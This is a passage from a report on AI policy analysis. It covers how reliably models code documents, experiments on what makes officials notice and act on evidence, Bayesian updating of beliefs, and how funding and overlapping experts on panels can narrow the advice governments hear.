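Finally, people should code a sample of the documents themselves without seeing the model's answers. Raw agreement can be misleading. If a person and a model each find ten audit requirements among 100 provisions, but only five are the same, they still agree on 90 provisions, mostly because both correctly ignore the many that have nothing to do with audits. Yet the model has missed half of what the person found. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, is only 0.44 in this example, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The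 four experts who rated costs for Barnett and colleagues averaged 0.48 with one another. If people agree no better than that, they should clarify the rubric before asking a model to apply it.

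## Whether officials use the analysis, and who supplies it

Careful checking makes an analysis more reliable, but the official who asked for it may still ignore it. Researchers have run a few experiments on what makes officials notice evidence, believe it and act on it. Only one of the experiments below concerned AI policy. The rest dealt with taxes, city services and development aid, where policies are often cheaper and less disputed than AI rules, so their results may not fully apply to AI policy.

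### Getting a legislator's attention

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports an AI experiment from late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, sending each one of six messages at random. The messages contained a story (such as the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition), facts about AI, or, for a control group, only background on the think tank. Each type had one version about technological competition and another about ethics.

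Emails that used facts raised engagement by 28% relative to the control group, and emails that used stories raised it by 34%. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. Engagement meant clicking on a link, or registering for or attending a webinar. If 5% of the control group had engaged, for example, the rate would have been 6.4% with facts and 6.7% with stories, and more than 90% of offices would still have ignored the email. Emails about ethics did as well as those about competition.

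In a later article, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, Schiff and Schiff (2024) call the stories at least as persuasive as expert information. That goes a little too far, because a click shows curiosity, and the researchers did not measure what legislators came to believe or how they voted. An analyst can reasonably open a brief with a real case if the next sentence explains how common such cases are.

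Legislators in states that had not yet passed AI laws engaged more, which suggests sending a brief before a legislature has settled its approach. Legislatures with more staff and money also engaged more, so those that most need help are the least likely to engage with an email. The results may also be out of date. Legislators from both parties responded to the ethical messages in 2021, but Schiff has since surveyed 129 state legislators for *How New Issues Become Polarized*, which examines whether AI policy is becoming partisan.

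### From evidence to a changed policy

An experiment in Brazil measured what officials did as well as what interested them. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues studied 1,818 mayors who attended a convention in late 2016, shortly before their terms began. The researchers invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute session about studies in which reminder letters persuaded more people to pay their taxes. The presenter avoided jargon, showed an example letter and handed out a printed brief. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited asked whether each municipality sent reminders.

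Attending the session raised the probability of sending them by about 10 percentage points; in the control group, 32% of municipalities sent them. But only 38% of the invited mayors came, so the invitation raised the probability by about four points. The estimated effect of attending is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about zero to 21 points.

A licensing system for frontier AI would be more expensive, harder to set up and more controversial than sending reminder letters, so a similar session about licensing would probably change fewer decisions. Hjort and colleagues also cannot rule out that a recommendation without any evidence would have worked as well.

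The start of a term is a sensible time to present a brief because a new mayor has years left to act on it, though the researchers did not test other dates. They invited only mayors, but tax officials' beliefs about the letters also became more accurate. The printed brief may have helped by giving mayors something to pass on, so analysts should write briefs that colleagues who missed the meeting can understand.

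Even a city that has tested a policy itself may not keep it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials in 30 US cities, mostly of small changes to letters and emails. The cities went on to use 20 of the 73 ideas, or 27%.

| Trials | Ideas the city later used |
|---|---|
| No effect or a negative effect | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Positive effect, not statistically significant | 6 of 24 (25%) |
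| Positive and statistically significant effect | 10 of 33 (30%) |
| The city had to create a new letter or email | 6 of 52 (12%) |
| The city changed one it already sent | 14 of 21 (67%) |

The first three rows divide the trials by result, and the last two divide the same trials by type of message. Experts surveyed for the study had expected cities to adopt 47% of the ideas with a significant positive effect. There were too few trials to rule out a moderate influence of the evidence, but the difference between new and existing messages is too large to be plausibly due to chance. DellaVigna and colleagues think the main reason is inertia. A department that already sends a letter every year will send the improved version next year, while a new letter needs someone to organise it.

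Nobody has repeated this study with AI rules, but it suggests how the minister in the incident-reporting example could make the policy last. If companies already report cyberattacks to a regulator, officials could add an AI section to the existing reporting form instead of building a separate system. SB 53 similarly gave legal force to safety frameworks that many developers already published. An options paper should therefore name the office that would run each option and the existing process it would use.

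### How officials read uncertain results

An official who reads a study also has to decide how much to change their mind. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested this mainly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops, where 162 policymakers, aid staff and researchers completed the survey. Participants estimated how well a development programme would work and how sure they were, then saw results that varied in size and precision and estimated again.

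The researchers compared the answers with Bayesian updating, the standard rule for combining an old belief with new evidence:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

k = V / (V + S)

Here V is the variance of the old belief and S is the variance of the study's result. A more precise study has a smaller S, so it should change the estimate more.

Suppose an official expects a confidential reporting rule to bring in four extra reports a year, with a variance of 4, and a pilot study finds ten. If the pilot's variance is also 4, k, the weight on the pilot's result, is 0.5 and the new estimate is seven. If the pilot's variance is 36, k is 0.1 and the new estimate is 4.6. An official who ignored precision might use a k of 0.3 for either pilot and get 5.8, which is too low after the precise pilot and too high after the imprecise one.

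Vivalt and Coville found that participants paid too little attention to how precise results were and changed their minds more for good news than for bad. Together, these biases could lead people to expect an effect almost 10% larger than Bayes' rule implies, with a 95% range that is 31% too narrow. The biases of researchers who took part did not differ significantly from those of policymakers, so analysts may have them too.

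The evidence for a good-news bias is mixed. Hjort and colleagues looked for it in a separate experiment with 764 Brazilian officials and found little sign of it. The two studies agree more on how to present evidence. The Brazilian officials gave more weight to larger studies, and the workshop participants responded better to precision when they saw a sample size instead of a confidence interval. A summary for officials of the trial of AI help in the laboratory should therefore state that only nine of 153 people completed the core tasks in the same sentence as it compares the groups, and can give the confidence interval afterwards.

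Officials also want to know whether a policy would work where they are. *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of the evidence at once to see which ones influence people's choices. Effect size, local context and feasibility influenced policymakers' recommendations most. This supports putting a rough cost and the responsible agency's name on the first page of an analysis, although this experiment was not about AI either.

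Some officials may ask a chatbot instead of reading that page. According to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026), 27% of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. The most common use was background research. Analysts should assume that software will shorten their briefs, which is another reason to keep qualifications next to claims.

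### An interest is not the same as a bias

The companies that make these chatbots have a stake in AI law, which gives them a reason to prefer some conclusions over others. To show bias, a critic needs evidence that this stake changed the conclusion.

Several earlier cases show the difference between having a conflict of interest and producing biased work. OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath was an obvious conflict of interest, but GPT-5.4 Pro's scores showed no sign of an unfair advantage. Fei-Fei Li's AI startup also gave her a conflict of interest, yet the California group she co-led recommended mandatory disclosure. Mueller's €31 billion estimate is closer to demonstrated bias, because it treated all AI as high-risk, an error that favoured his think tank's position. But we can't tell from the arithmetic whether money, conviction or haste caused the error.

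For the best-known study of industry influence on AI policy, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems governments consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, and ten mentioned the capture of academic research, for example through funding. These counts don't measure how much any policy changed.

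SB 53 provides more direct evidence of influence, since legislators removed its audit requirement to address opponents' concerns. That influence was not necessarily improper, because some of the objections to audits were serious. A critic who calls it improper would have to show that legislators gave way on a point where the evidence was against the companies.

Philanthropists also pay for much of the advice. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, with money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), was supporting more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics argued that the fellows drew attention towards catastrophic risks and away from present harms, and that licensing rules could protect the leading AI companies.

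Horizon describes itself as non-partisan and says it takes no positions on policy, and the offices that host its fellows direct their work. These points reasonably answer the charge that the funder dictates advice, and Congress does need people who understand AI. But they don't fully answer the concern that funders influence which issues get attention. If a foundation pays for eight of the ten available analyses and all eight concern catastrophic risks, a legislator may hear little about discrimination or jobs, even if every analysis is accurate. A company that paid only for research on AI's benefits could skew what legislators hear in the same way.

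### The same experts in several reports

Overlap among the experts can also narrow the advice a government hears. Yoshua Bengio had a role in four of the documents discussed earlier.

| Document | Bengio's role | Other connections |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Chair | Members of its writing team gave input on the OECD scenarios |
| UN panel's preliminary report | Co-chair | Cites the International AI Safety Report several times |
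| OECD scenarios by Hobbs and colleagues | One of nine interviewees | Stuart Russell, another interviewee, co-chairs the group that reviewed them |
| *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* | One of 24 reviewers of the draft | Relies mainly on the first International AI Safety Report for the state of the technology |

The overlap extends beyond Bengio. The author list of the 2025 International AI Safety Report includes Russell, five of the OECD's other interviewees, and Rishi Bommasani, one of the two lead writers of the California report. Jonas Sandbrink, another OECD interviewee, works at the UK AI Security Institute, which helped to run the 2026 edition. Mila, the institute that Bengio founded, also helped to run that edition, and several members of its community contributed to the UN report.

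Bengio had the final say on the International AI Safety Report, but he only reviewed a draft of the California report, and the California group could ignore his comments. He influenced the California report more through its reliance on his earlier report than through his review.

Agreement among overlapping reports is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 50% chance that a risk is serious, and that an expert report is three times as likely to call a serious risk serious as to call a minor one serious. One such report should raise the minister's estimate to 75%, and four independent ones should raise it to almost 99%. But if the last three only repeat the first one's judgement, the estimate should stay at 75%. The real reports are partly independent, because each had its own writers and considered some evidence of its own, so their effect should fall between these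 two cases.

Different authors can also depend on the same data. Reports by the OECD and the UK's Government Office for Science both used METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. If those measurements overstate progress, both reports may too, no matter who writes them. An official who sees two reports agree should check where the key figure came from before treating them as independent evidence.

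There is a good argument for accepting some overlap. Few people understand frontier models, have time to serve on a panel and can explain their views to governments. A ban on serving twice would exclude some of the best-informed people, and later panels might repeat mistakes that earlier ones had corrected. Overlap also doesn't prevent disagreement. Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to spread slowly, is a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report and also reviewed the California draft.

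The shortage of experts gives panels more reason to share reviewers than to share chairs. A panel may need one of a few specialists to check a passage on model evaluations, but many more people could lead the work or edit the summary. The shortage also matters less for questions about employment, law or public administration, where economists, lawyers and former regulators have relevant experience.

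### What panels do about it

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Readers can use the laboratory trial's account of its funders' role, for example, to see which choices to examine. But disclosure usually concerns money, and readers may also want to know about views, such as Bengio's and Russell's public warnings that advanced AI could escape human control. Panels could also list the other assessments each member has worked on, so that officials don't have to compare membership lists by hand.

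Open comment lets people outside the panel find mistakes. The European Commission, for example, raised its lowest compute threshold after a consultation. Open comment works less well when readers cannot see who made each comment, as with the feedback on the California draft.

Panels can also choose members who are likely to disagree. The OECD group's co-chairs come from a university, a company and a government, and the UN panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, according to Mila. Members from different countries may still have similar training and rely on the same studies. A panel testing a conclusion about AI and jobs would probably gain more from a second labour economist who doubts it than from another computer scientist from a different country.

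Disagreements among experts are useful to officials when they are published. The International AI Safety Report's rules allow dissent to be published. The OECD group's summary of its September 2023 meetings has a section on where members differed. One member wanted the group to put AI's broad effects on society ahead of AI safety, while another considered safety work essential to governments' ability to regulate. Members also disagreed about whether nuclear weapons are a useful comparison for AI.

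The OECD summary does not name the group's members because they met under the Chatham House Rule. The rule helps company employees and civil servants speak freely, but it means readers cannot check whether members' opinions followed their employers' interests. A panel could withhold names but publish how many members from each type of employer held each view. If every industry member opposed audits and nearly everyone else supported them, a minister would know to ask the industry members for their evidence, although the split would not prove bias.
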